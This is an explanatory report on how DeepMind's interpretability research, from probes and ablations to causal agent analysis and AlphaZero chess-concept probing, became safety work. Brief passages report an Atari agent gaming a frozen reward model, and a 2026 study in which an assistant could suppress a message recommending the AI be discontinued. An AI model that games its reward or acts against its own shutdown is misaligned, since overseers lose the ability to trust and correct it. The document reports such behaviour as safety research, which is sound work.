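# DeepMind's interpretability research and how it became safety work, 2021 to early 2023

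## Background: DeepMind, AI safety and ways of looking inside a network

Interpretability is research that explains what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it learns. The trained network is a very long list of numbers that nobody can read like a program. At DeepMind, the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory behind the Go program AlphaGo, researchers began this work at different times and for different reasons. By early 2023, part of it had become a single project inside the company's Alignment team, which worked on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. This report examines how separate studies became one safety project, and how much of the work researchers did for the sake of safety rather than only describing it that way afterwards.

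Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 it was a London laboratory under Alphabet, Google's parent company. It ran separately from Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group, until Alphabet combined the two in April 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. DeepMind had its own technical safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021) describes Shah as a research scientist on DeepMind's "technical AGI safety team". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

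### What happens inside a network

A small neural network could be built to report whether White's queen is under attack in a chess position. Its input is a list of 768 numbers, one for each combination of the 64 squares and the 12 kinds of piece. Each number is 1 if that kind of piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers W, and passes each result through a simple function σ. One common choice of σ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer does the same with the resulting list, σ(xW), and the last layer produces one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the queen is under attack.

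The entries of W are the network's parameters. After training, they stay the same for every position. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations, and they change with each position. Each activation in a layer belongs to one unit, or neuron.

Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the training program feeds in a batch of positions with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at a given step, so researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared. Many of DeepMind's best-known systems learned by reinforcement learning instead. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in a game or simulated world and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Layers, activations and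 checkpoints work the same way in both kinds of training.

### Behaviour, probes and circuits

The queen network could give the right answer in 99 per cent of ordinary positions and still have learned the wrong rule. If nearly every attacked queen in the training data had left its starting square, d1, the rule "the queen has moved" would score almost as well as the real one.

A behavioural experiment can distinguish the two rules. In one position, the queen is on d1, a black bishop is on g4 and the squares between them are empty. In another, the queen is in the middle of the board and no enemy piece can reach it. A network that has learned only "the queen has moved" gets both positions wrong. A few hundred such positions would show which of the two rules the network had learned, and the researcher needs no access to the network's insides. But the experiment can only compare rules that somebody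 thought of. A network that traces lines across the board and one that has memorized a long list of typical attacks might give identical answers on the whole test, then differ on a position that nobody tried.

The problem has a formal version for goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, raises it in discussing inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. For example, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. The observer can recover the reward if the person is fully rational and the observer can choose the tasks, but without such strong assumptions the problem has no general solution. Anyone who tries to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour faces much the same difficulty.

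A probe uses the activations as its data. The researcher runs, say, 10,000 positions through the queen network, records the second layer's activations for each, and trains a very simple model, often just a weighted sum, to predict some property of the position from them, such as whether a black bishop shares a diagonal with the queen. The researcher then tests the probe on new positions. High accuracy means that the second layer contains this information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Researchers keep the probe simple because the position already determines the answer, so a powerful enough probe could work it out by itself, and its accuracy would reflect its own ability rather than the network's. For the same reason, it helps to train a second probe on the raw input. If that one does equally well, the network's layers have not made the property any easier to predict.

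No probe can establish that the network uses the information. The facts about bishops could be a by-product in the second layer that no later layer uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, lists this as an unsolved problem, since probes detect correlations rather than causes.

To find out what a component causes, a researcher has to intervene on the network. One way is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this by clamping activations to zero in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a DeepMind study of image classifiers. Their results show that a unit can carry information about a class even if the network makes little use of it. They gave each unit a selectivity score, (m −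 r)/(m + r), where m is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and r is its average for all the other classes. The score is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. Units with high scores are the ones an observer might be tempted to call "cat detectors".

Yet removing highly selective units often did little harm. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the analysis covered groups of units that apply the same filter across the picture. The correlation there was −0.428, so more selective groups tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity is an imperfect measure, since a unit with a little information about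 every class gets a low score, but they found similar results with a broader measure of information.

Ablation can also mislead. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, so the size of the effect depends on the replacement value the researcher chooses. A network may also hold the same information in several units, so removing one changes nothing even though the information matters a great deal. Morcos and colleagues expect this in networks that memorize their data under dropout, a training method that switches off units at random.

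A full account of a computation needs many such tests. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work in three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the proposal. For the queen network, the proposal might be that some first-layer units respond to a bishop and a queen on the same diagonal, that others respond to a piece between them, and that a second-layer unit becomes active when there is a bishop on the diagonal and no piece in its way. A set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation is called a circuit. The proposal predicts that silencing the second-layer unit will make the network miss attacks by bishops but still detect attacks by knights. This prediction could easily fail, so if it holds, the researcher has grounds for saying what the network will do with bishops in untested positions, though the test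 doesn't show how the network handles knights.

Mechanistic interpretability, in the narrower sense, is the attempt to recover a network's computation component by component. Sharkey and colleagues also count probes under the name, as "concept-based" work that starts from a human concept and searches for components to match it. Reverse engineering starts from the components and works out what they do. The difference matters because a researcher who starts with a list of concepts can find only what is on the list. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a probe for carried digits would not have found it.

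The main practical obstacle is that a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If one unit in the queen network helped represent both pinned knights and castled kings, ablating it would disturb both, and the result would be hard to interpret.

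### Transformers

Large language models, the subject of DeepMind's later circuit studies, use a network design called the transformer. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. The DeepMind paper *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a kind of memory, which each layer reads before adding its own result for later layers to read.

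The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works much like the layers of the queen network and transforms the information at each position separately.

An attention head works in two stages. It first computes a grid of weights, A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), where x is the table of running vectors, with one row per token, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights set how much each position takes from every other position, so the matrix W_QK determines where the information comes from. The head then adds A x W_OV to the residual stream, with the matrix W_OV determining what information is carried across. Because the contributions of all the heads in a layer are added together, a researcher can delete one head's term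 without changing the rest of that layer, which makes transformers convenient for ablation.

A transformer might receive the moves of a chess game as text and have to answer whether the queen is under attack. The token for the bishop's move to g4 may be far back in the sequence, so some head must carry that information forward to the last position, where the answer appears. Finding a circuit in a transformer means working out which heads and MLP layers perform tasks like this. Sharkey and colleagues point out that heads, too, can perform several tasks at once, which makes circuits harder to find.

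### Interpretability at DeepMind before 2020

DeepMind's early safety research focused on how agents behave. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents and sorted safety problems into specification and robustness. An agent has a specification problem if it collects reward through a loophole its designers overlooked, and a robustness problem if it fails because its surroundings differ from those in training. Neither category covers how to verify that an agent is free of these problems.

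In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and a third category, assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, based its whole programme on these categories, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used them to sort the field. In the workshop's wording, specification means defining a system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during its operation.

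Interpretability was listed under assurance, along with monitoring, privacy and interruptibility (whether people can still stop the system). The workshop gave it the task of determining, before large-scale deployment, whether a system works as intended, even when nobody has formally specified what it should do. The entry doesn't mention systems that hide their aims, which later became a central worry.

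*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, from November 2018, gave interpretability a similarly modest place. The plan was to train a reward model, a network that learns from human feedback what a user wants, and then to train the agent on the reward model's scores. The paper also reproduced evidence that this can fail. When experimenters froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted. The paper listed five ways to establish trust in agents trained this way: careful design, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Its one paragraph on interpretability called most networks black boxes, but cited early work as grounds for some optimism, such as plots of agents' internal states and measurements of how sensitive a model is to human concepts. The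 paper also described "safety certificates" that could persuade an outside party to trust a system. These could take the form of evidence of interpretability, but also of a score on a secret test suite or a machine-checked proof, so a laboratory might build a good case for a system's safety with very little interpretability.

Other DeepMind researchers were meanwhile studying the insides of networks for scientific reasons. Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks generalize to new data while others only memorize. They found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorized, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. They suggested that people who train networks might use robustness to this removal, called ablation, to decide when to stop training or which settings to use. Across 192 networks, this robustness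 had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Safety researchers had some contact with people who would later do interpretability at DeepMind. According to the acknowledgments in the 2018 agenda, Tom McGrath gave detailed feedback on it, and he later worked on both the study of chess concepts in AlphaZero and *Tracr*. But an acknowledgment is weak evidence of a common programme, and the agenda's examples of promising interpretability research do not include the ablation study that DeepMind colleagues had released eight months earlier.

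## Experiments on agents' behaviour by DeepMind's safety researchers, 2020 to 2021

Tom McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik, who both later worked on mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote two DeepMind papers on experiments with small artificial agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a technical report from a group called AGI Safety Analysis, treats the agent as a black box and looks for the causes of its behaviour by changing its surroundings. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared the memory of trained networks with that of ideal agents whose workings are fully known. Pedro Ortega, who had helped draw up DeepMind's three-part division of AI safety in 2018, also co-wrote both papers.

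The 2021 report has "safety" in its title, and its abstract gives the reason: "finding human-understandable explanations of how they work is essential for their safe deployment". The 2019 *Safe Machine Learning* workshop had likewise called for interpretability to help check systems before large-scale deployment.

### Why watching an agent is not enough

One of the report's test worlds is a small maze with a floor of either grass or sand and a reward pill at one of two ends. Suppose the pill is always on the left when the floor is grass and on the right when it is sand. An agent trained in this maze may learn to go to the pill, as its designers wanted, or it may learn to turn left on grass and right on sand. Both rules produce the same behaviour and earn full reward, so an analyst could not tell which one the agent had learned by watching it, no matter how many episodes they watched.

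The analyst can draw the possibilities as a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The way the maze is built determines both the floor F and the pill's position R, and either might influence the agent's turn T. Because F and R have a common cause, even a strong association between R and T is weak evidence that R influences T, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Causal analysis therefore distinguishes two quantities. P(T = left | R = left) is the share of left turns among the episodes in which the pill happened to be on the left. P(T = left | do(R = left)) is the share of left turns when an experimenter puts the pill on the left and lets the floor vary as before. In this maze the second quantity is an average over the two floors:

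P(T = left | do(R = left)) = P(grass) × P(T = left | R = left, grass) + P(sand) × P(T = left | R = left, sand)

The last factor is difficult to get from observation because a maze with sand and a left-hand pill never occurs in the ordinary data. The analyst has to build that maze and put the agent in it.

If the two floors are equally common, agents that follow one of the rules without error would give these values:

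| Quantity | Agent that follows the pill | Agent that follows the floor |
|---|---|---|
| P(left \| pill on the left) | 1 | 1 |
| P(left \| do(pill on the left)) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(left \| do(grass)) | 0.5 | 1 |

The two trained agents in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* came close to this pattern. Both reached the pill in nearly every ordinary episode. When the experimenter set the pill's position independently of the floor, one agent still reached it, but the other reached it only about half the time.

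### Six questions for an analyst

The maze is one of six use cases, each built around a question that an analyst might ask about an agent:

- Does the agent respond to the reward, or to something that merely accompanies it?
- Does it remember information internally, or does it store the information in its surroundings?
- Does its behaviour carry over to changed environments?
- What would it have done in an episode already observed if one thing had been different?
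- Which of several possible causal models produces the observed behaviour?
- Through which intermediate steps does a factor influence a decision?

The report's claim is that observation alone cannot answer any of them.

To answer some of these questions, researchers need to intervene on the agent. Suppose a cue at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. An agent without internal memory could still succeed by walking along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, so that its position stores the answer. An experimenter can test for this by moving the agent to the opposite wall halfway down. If it then turns the wrong way, it was relying on its position.

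The counterfactual question needs more than an intervention, because it concerns an episode that is already over. Suppose an agent wants red pills in half of its episodes and green pills in the other half. In one episode it went left and took a red pill, leaving a green one on the right. The question is whether it would have gone right if the pills had been swapped. In new episodes with the pills swapped, the agent would go right only half the time. In the original episode, however, its choice shows that it wanted red. The analyst infers this hidden preference, keeps it fixed, swaps the pills in the causal model and recomputes the outcome, which is that the agent would certainly have gone right. This step relies on the causal model being correct, because nobody can rerun the original episode with the same hidden preference.

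### What the method demands of the analyst

All these experiments depend on the experimenter choosing the right variables. If the maze had a mark on the wall beside the pill, and the experimenter always moved the two together, the test would have replaced one confounder with another, because an agent that followed the mark would behave the same as one that followed the pill.

Some of this difficulty does not show in such small test worlds. Two floors and two pill positions make four mazes, so a simulator can run them all. Twenty features with two values each would make 1,048,576 combinations, and in a realistic environment the analyst would not have a complete list of features.

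The explanations also don't describe the agent's internal workings. The report's "causal mechanisms" connect things like floors, pills and turns. Knowing that the floor determines an agent's turn is useful, and is enough to reject the agent, but it doesn't show which parts of the network detect the floor or what the agent would do on a third type of floor. The method does, however, work on any agent that an experimenter can run in a simulator, whatever its design.

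Bellot, Richens and Everitt later treated the problem of new environments mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They describe an agent's choices using a causal model of how the agent sees the world. They call the agent weakly predictable after a change in the environment if an observer can rule out at least one action as provably sub-optimal for it. Even this much prediction is possible only under certain conditions.

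DeepMind's 2021 experiments started from systems that everyone already regarded as agents. In 2022, DeepMind extended the causal approach with a formal definition of agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. It also presented an experimental procedure to help assess whether a system contains an agent (Google DeepMind, 2022).

Whether a machine could take over the analyst's part was an open question in 2021. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) offers some evidence. It tested whether the language model GPT-4o could work out three types of black box: programs, formal languages and mathematical equations. The model did significantly better on all three when it could choose its own test inputs than when it only received examples. However, the data it collected were not always more informative for a separate Bayesian algorithm.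 The model's experiments seem to have suited its own hypotheses, which is a reason for caution about relying on it for the whole analysis.

Researchers have also moved experiments like those of 2021 from mazes to language models. *Propensity Inference* (2026) places models in environments where they can act against human intentions. In one, an assistant that prioritizes messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, can suppress a message recommending that the AI be discontinued. The experimenters change features of the environment, such as whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything, and other language models judge how the rate of such acts changes. The paper avoids the term "misaligned behaviour" because it suggests that the cause lies in the model's values, when the observations often permit other explanations. Knowing which feature of the environment changes the behaviour doesn't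 settle what inside the system produces it.

### Comparing trained agents with ideal ones

Mikulik and colleagues did look inside their agents. They studied meta-learning, in which a network trains on many short, similar tasks so that it learns to adapt during each new one. Their networks had a memory layer called an LSTM, which passes a list of numbers from one time step to the next. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network can adapt to a new task only by changing what is in that memory.

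Earlier theoretical work had argued that this training should produce Bayes-optimal agents. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probabilities for the tasks it might face, updates them correctly after each observation, and so achieves the best possible average result. The simplest of the tasks shows why training might lead there. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network sees the tosses one by one and has to give a probability for the next. The Bayes-optimal predictor needs just two numbers:

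α = 1 + number of heads, β = 1 + number of tails, probability of heads = α / (α + β)

After heads, tails, heads, the values are α = 3 and β = 2, and the prediction is 3/5. Training pushes the network towards this Bayesian answer without giving it the formula. Among all the training episodes that begin with heads, tails, heads, the next toss is heads in about three out of five, and the training penalty is lowest when the network's predicted probability matches that frequency.

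Mikulik and colleagues used 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin task. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown rewards and has to balance trying both against pulling the one that looks better. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the results cover ten training runs per task.

For the prediction tasks, the experimenters gave both agents the same observations and measured the gap between their predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. If the ideal prediction is 0.6, a prediction of 0.58 gives a divergence of about 0.0008 and a prediction of 0.9 gives about 0.31. They added these gaps over the 20 steps and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. In the bandit tasks, several strategies can be equally good, so the experimenters compared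 the agents' rewards instead of their choices.

The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents by these measures. In the examples shown, they also handled 30-step episodes, which were longer than any in training. Separate training runs differed at first and then converged on the same behaviour.

### Testing whether one agent can simulate another

Matching behaviour could still come from different internal methods, so the experimenters borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. Both kinds of agent can be described as state machines, which at each step combine an input with their current state to produce an output and move to a new state. A machine M simulates a machine N if a function φ translates every state of N into a state of M that behaves equivalently. For any given input, M must give the same output in the translated state as N gives in the original,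 and if the input takes N from one state to another, it must take M between the corresponding translated states.

Mikulik and colleagues count two machines as computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other. In the coin task, for example, one machine might store the full sequence of tosses and another only the counts of heads and tails. The counting machine can simulate the sequence machine because every sequence translates into a pair of counts. The sequence machine cannot simulate the counting machine, because the pair "two heads, one tail" corresponds to three different sequences and a function can return only one of them.

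Neural networks have continuous states, so the experiment tests this relation approximately. It first gives both agents identical inputs. In the bandit tasks, the trained network plays, and the ideal agent receives the same sequence of actions and rewards. The network's state consists of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces these to as many as the ideal agent needs, between two and four. After training, these captured between 88 and 97 per cent of the variation in the network's states.

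A second, smaller network then learned the translation φ from 500 episodes. The experimenters tested φ on 500 new episodes. They measured the state dissimilarity, which is the average squared difference between a translated state and the other agent's actual state. They also measured the output dissimilarity, which is the difference between what the first agent did and what the second agent does from the translated state. They ran the whole procedure in both directions.

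Translating the trained network's states into the ideal agent's worked very well, with both kinds of dissimilarity close to zero. Translating in the other direction was less reliable. The states often matched, but when the experimenters placed a translated state into the network, the network's output sometimes differed noticeably from the ideal agent's.

Mikulik and colleagues think the cause is that the networks remember more than they need. The sequences heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads put the ideal agent in the same state, but may put the network in two different states. Nothing in training penalizes this extra information. A translation trained to minimize squared error would tend to return the average of the two states, which the network might never enter by itself. The compression could also contribute. To place a translated state into the network, the experimenters use average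 values for the components that φ does not supply, and some of those components may affect the output.

Success in the first direction shows that the ideal agent's statistics can be recovered from the network's memory but, like a probe's accuracy, does not show that the network uses them. The low output dissimilarity adds little here, because the outputs have to agree closely if the network already behaves like the ideal agent and its states translate accurately into the ideal agent's states. The second direction is the stronger test because it intervenes on the network's memory and observes the effect, but its results were mixed.

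State dissimilarity was often no higher for the untrained networks than for the trained ones. A large network with random parameters tends to map each history to a different point in memory, so a flexible enough translation can recover the statistics from these points even though the network has learned nothing. Low state dissimilarity is therefore not enough to show that training produced a Bayesian computation.

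### Reviewers' objections and later uses

Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference, raised similar doubts in the reviews published with the paper. One could not tell whether the structural result came from the agents or from the neural network used for the translation, and asked for a comparison with agents of limited memory. The published appendix includes results on how well such agents perform. Another reviewer thought the failed reverse translation might mean that the networks had learned accidental correlations, which could make them behave differently on unfamiliar tasks. A third objected that success on a two-armed bandit after 100 million training trials was poor evidence for claims about agents in general. That reviewer quoted an abstract in which meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, a claim softened to "might serve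 as" in the final version.

All the reviewers were positive in the end, and Mikulik and colleagues gave a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS in December 2020. The meta-reviewer remained sceptical that tasks with exact solutions resemble important problems. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the test is most informative when researchers already have a complete account of the right answer, and they will rarely have one for a system whose goals worry them. Mikulik and colleagues reply that the simulation test can compare any two agents, even if neither is optimal, but they acknowledge that it is hard to generate reference episodes that cover enough of what a complex agent might experience.

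Safety is less central to this paper than to the 2021 report. The abstract does not mention it, and the introduction names it last among the questions that a better understanding of meta-learning could address. The broader impact statement, which NeurIPS required that year, gives a fuller argument. It says that understanding advanced systems is "of paramount importance for safe deployment and reliable operation", but acknowledges that such understanding may also help people build more capable systems. Its most specific safety proposal is to group agents that compute in the same way, so that a finding about one agent would apply to the rest of its group and could support automatic monitoring. The experiments tested a theory of meta-learning and would have been worth doing even without an interest in safety.

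A Bayes-optimal agent would not necessarily be safe either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents optimise only for the average return. They are indifferent to risk, and in a new situation they act as if they knew exactly how uncertain they should be. People tend to avoid both risk and situations where they don't know the odds, which can be an advantage where mistakes are dangerous. The paper proposes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to both risk and unknown odds.

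Researchers still use the simulation test to compare network designs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applied it to agents with additional modules that learn to make predictions. On a two-armed bandit task, these agents' internal states matched the Bayes-optimal ones more closely than an ordinary recurrent agent's did. The comparison again depended on tasks whose optimal solution researchers can compute.

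Research on language models has since combined interventions on internal states with experiments on behaviour. In games between several models, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) removes selected information from a model's internal state and then lets the game continue. This captures effects that measuring a single action would miss, because one changed action alters the history on which every later decision depends.

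## Finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Mikulik and colleagues could compare a network with an ideal agent only on tasks simple enough to have a known best solution. Chess has no known best solution, but players have studied it for centuries and have named much of what matters in a position, such as a pinned knight or an exposed king. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for these human concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The team came from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Demis Hassabis and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik.

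### Why AlphaZero

Researchers had already found units in an image classifier that respond to snow or mountain tops, and traces of grammar in language models. But these networks had learned from human photographs, labels and text, and none was better than people at its task. Their human-like concepts might have come from the human data, or from the networks being relatively simple. AlphaZero was a harder test because it learned chess only by playing against itself and, with its search procedure, plays better than any person. If its activations corresponded to human concepts, the network could not have picked them up from human games.

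McGrath and colleagues gave mainly scientific reasons for the study. If strong networks represent their subject in ways unrelated to human concepts, people will struggle to understand faithful explanations of what they do, and a long investigation is unlikely to yield much. Looking for known concepts was a relatively easy way to test whether this was the case. They also hoped that a superhuman system might contain useful patterns that people had missed. The introduction does not mention AI safety, although McGrath had co-written that year's report on causal analysis for AI safety. The question still matters for safety, because people can check a superhuman system by inspecting its network only if they can recognize something there.

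McGrath and colleagues classed their main method as concept-based. They mentioned low-level mechanistic work as an alternative, but tried it only in a preliminary way. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) instead presents the study as an attempt to test findings from mechanistic interpretability on a system that had never seen human data.

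### The network and its training

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out sequences of moves. Given a position, the network computes a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value between −1 and 1, which predicts the result of the game. The search uses the policy to choose which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, so their findings concern what it computes before any search.

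The input describes the current position and the seven before it as 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, or 7,616 numbers in total. Twenty residual blocks then process it. A residual block adds its own result to the activations it receives:

zₗ = ReLU(zₗ₋₁ + gₗ(zₗ₋₁))

Here zₗ stands for the activations after block l, gₗ for the computation inside that block, and ReLU for the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each block produces 256 activations for every square of the board, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 in total.

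A block consists mainly of two convolutions, each of which updates the activations at a square using only those at that square and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore spreads across the board gradually. A bishop on a1 can capture a piece on h8 in one move, but it affects the activations at h8 only after several blocks.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, running 800 simulations of its search before each move. The network learns to predict the result of each game and the share of simulations the search gave each possible move. If a move received 600 of the 800 simulations, the policy's target for it would be 0.75. The policy's part of the training penalty is −Σ π log p, where π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. Because the search examines what happens after each move, this penalty indirectly trains the network to anticipate consequences without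 searching.

McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, a little longer than DeepMind had trained the original AlphaZero, with 4,096 positions in each step. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and switched self-play to the latest version of the network, so the games improved as the network did.

### Concepts as functions, and probes to find them

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a count, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or a score on a continuous scale.

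Many such functions already existed in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions by adding up terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. McGrath and colleagues chose this older version because earlier writers had compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. They took 93 concepts from it, such as the overall threat score, which is White's threats minus Black's. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own. Most of these describe more specific features, such as forks, pins, isolated pawns and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

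The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions to train the probes for continuous concepts, and two further sets of 30,000 for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some of these concepts are rare, so the training sets ranged from 50,363 to 100,000 positions. AlphaZero never trained on these games. Every checkpoint processed the same positions, so any change in a probe's score between checkpoints had to come from a change in the network.

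For a continuous concept, the probe is a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations after a block, g(z) = w·z + b. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

loss = (1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

where N is the number of training positions and cₙ is the concept's true value in position n. The first part is the average squared error. The second part makes the probe sparse, which means that most of its weights end up at zero. If λ is 0.006, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.003 to the loss, so it has to reduce the average squared error by more than 0.003 to be worth keeping. Without this penalty, a probe with so many weights could fit accidental patterns in its training data.

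The study's controls included a probe on the raw input and a test in which probes had to predict random numbers instead of a real concept. If the probes had predicted the random numbers well, good scores for real concepts would have meant little, but the scores for random targets were zero everywhere. The journal version (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) also treats the untrained network as a control, because even random parameters expand the input and could make a concept easier to predict.

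No computation can add information about a position that the input did not already contain, but a network's layers can make that information accessible to a simple observer, in this case a linear probe. McGrath and colleagues give the analogy of a picture with scrambled pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A rise in a probe's score measures how much more accessible the information has become.

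### Scores and what-when-where plots

For continuous concepts, McGrath and colleagues scored each probe with the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true value, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value over the test positions. Suppose four positions have true scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 0, and their squared distances from it sum to 8. If the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1, its squared errors sum to 2, so r² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The probe correctly identifies which side is ahead but underestimates each advantage by half. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

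For yes-or-no concepts, the score is s = 2 × accuracy − 1. A probe that classifies 90 of 100 positions correctly scores 0.8, and one that gets 50 right by guessing scores 0. This puts both kinds of concept on a similar scale.

For each concept, the researchers then plotted the probes' scores on a grid, with the network's blocks along one axis and the training steps along the other. They called these grids what-when-where plots because they show what concept becomes predictable, when in training, and where in the network. Two edges of the grid serve as controls, since depth 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network.

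### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, was very hard to predict early in training. The probes' accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks. So a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations could reproduce much of a human-designed evaluation, even though training had never rewarded AlphaZero for agreeing with it.

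Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically rose through the early blocks and stayed level after about the tenth. A second training run from different random parameters produced very similar plots.

Scores for being in check and for being able to capture the queen rose over the first several blocks. This fits the way convolutions spread information, because early blocks can detect a capture only if the attacking piece is near the queen. A separate analysis, which broke the activations into recurring patterns without using concept labels, supports this reading. After the first block, a pattern that tracked diagonal moves covered distances of at most three squares.

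A position contains a mate threat when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. The probes predicted mate threats with high accuracy, and their score kept rising through the whole network. In 2021, McGrath and colleagues concluded that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead" in the network itself. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded". The caution seems right, because a network might recognize a mate threat from the arrangement of the pieces around the king without working through any move.

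In well-trained networks, prediction scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked in early blocks and then dropped sharply. (The imbalance term compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. They also point out that AlphaZero seems to value material differently from Stockfish, so the falling scores might partly reflect a growing difference in how the two programs evaluate positions. The plots cannot distinguish these explanations, but they show that a researcher who examined only the last layer, a common practice at the time, could miss much of what the network had computed.

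The probes predicted some concepts poorly. Scores for the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop were low even at their peak, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe needs more weights to cover them, and the sparsity penalty may have discouraged this. Other concepts were easy to predict everywhere. A simple count of one player's material, for example, was available from the raw input.

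### The twelve queens

The probes' mistakes were informative too. For the probe of Stockfish's total score after block 10 of the fully trained network, McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the top 0.05 per cent of squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. The journal version describes them more precisely as positions in the middle of an exchange where White can recapture the queen.

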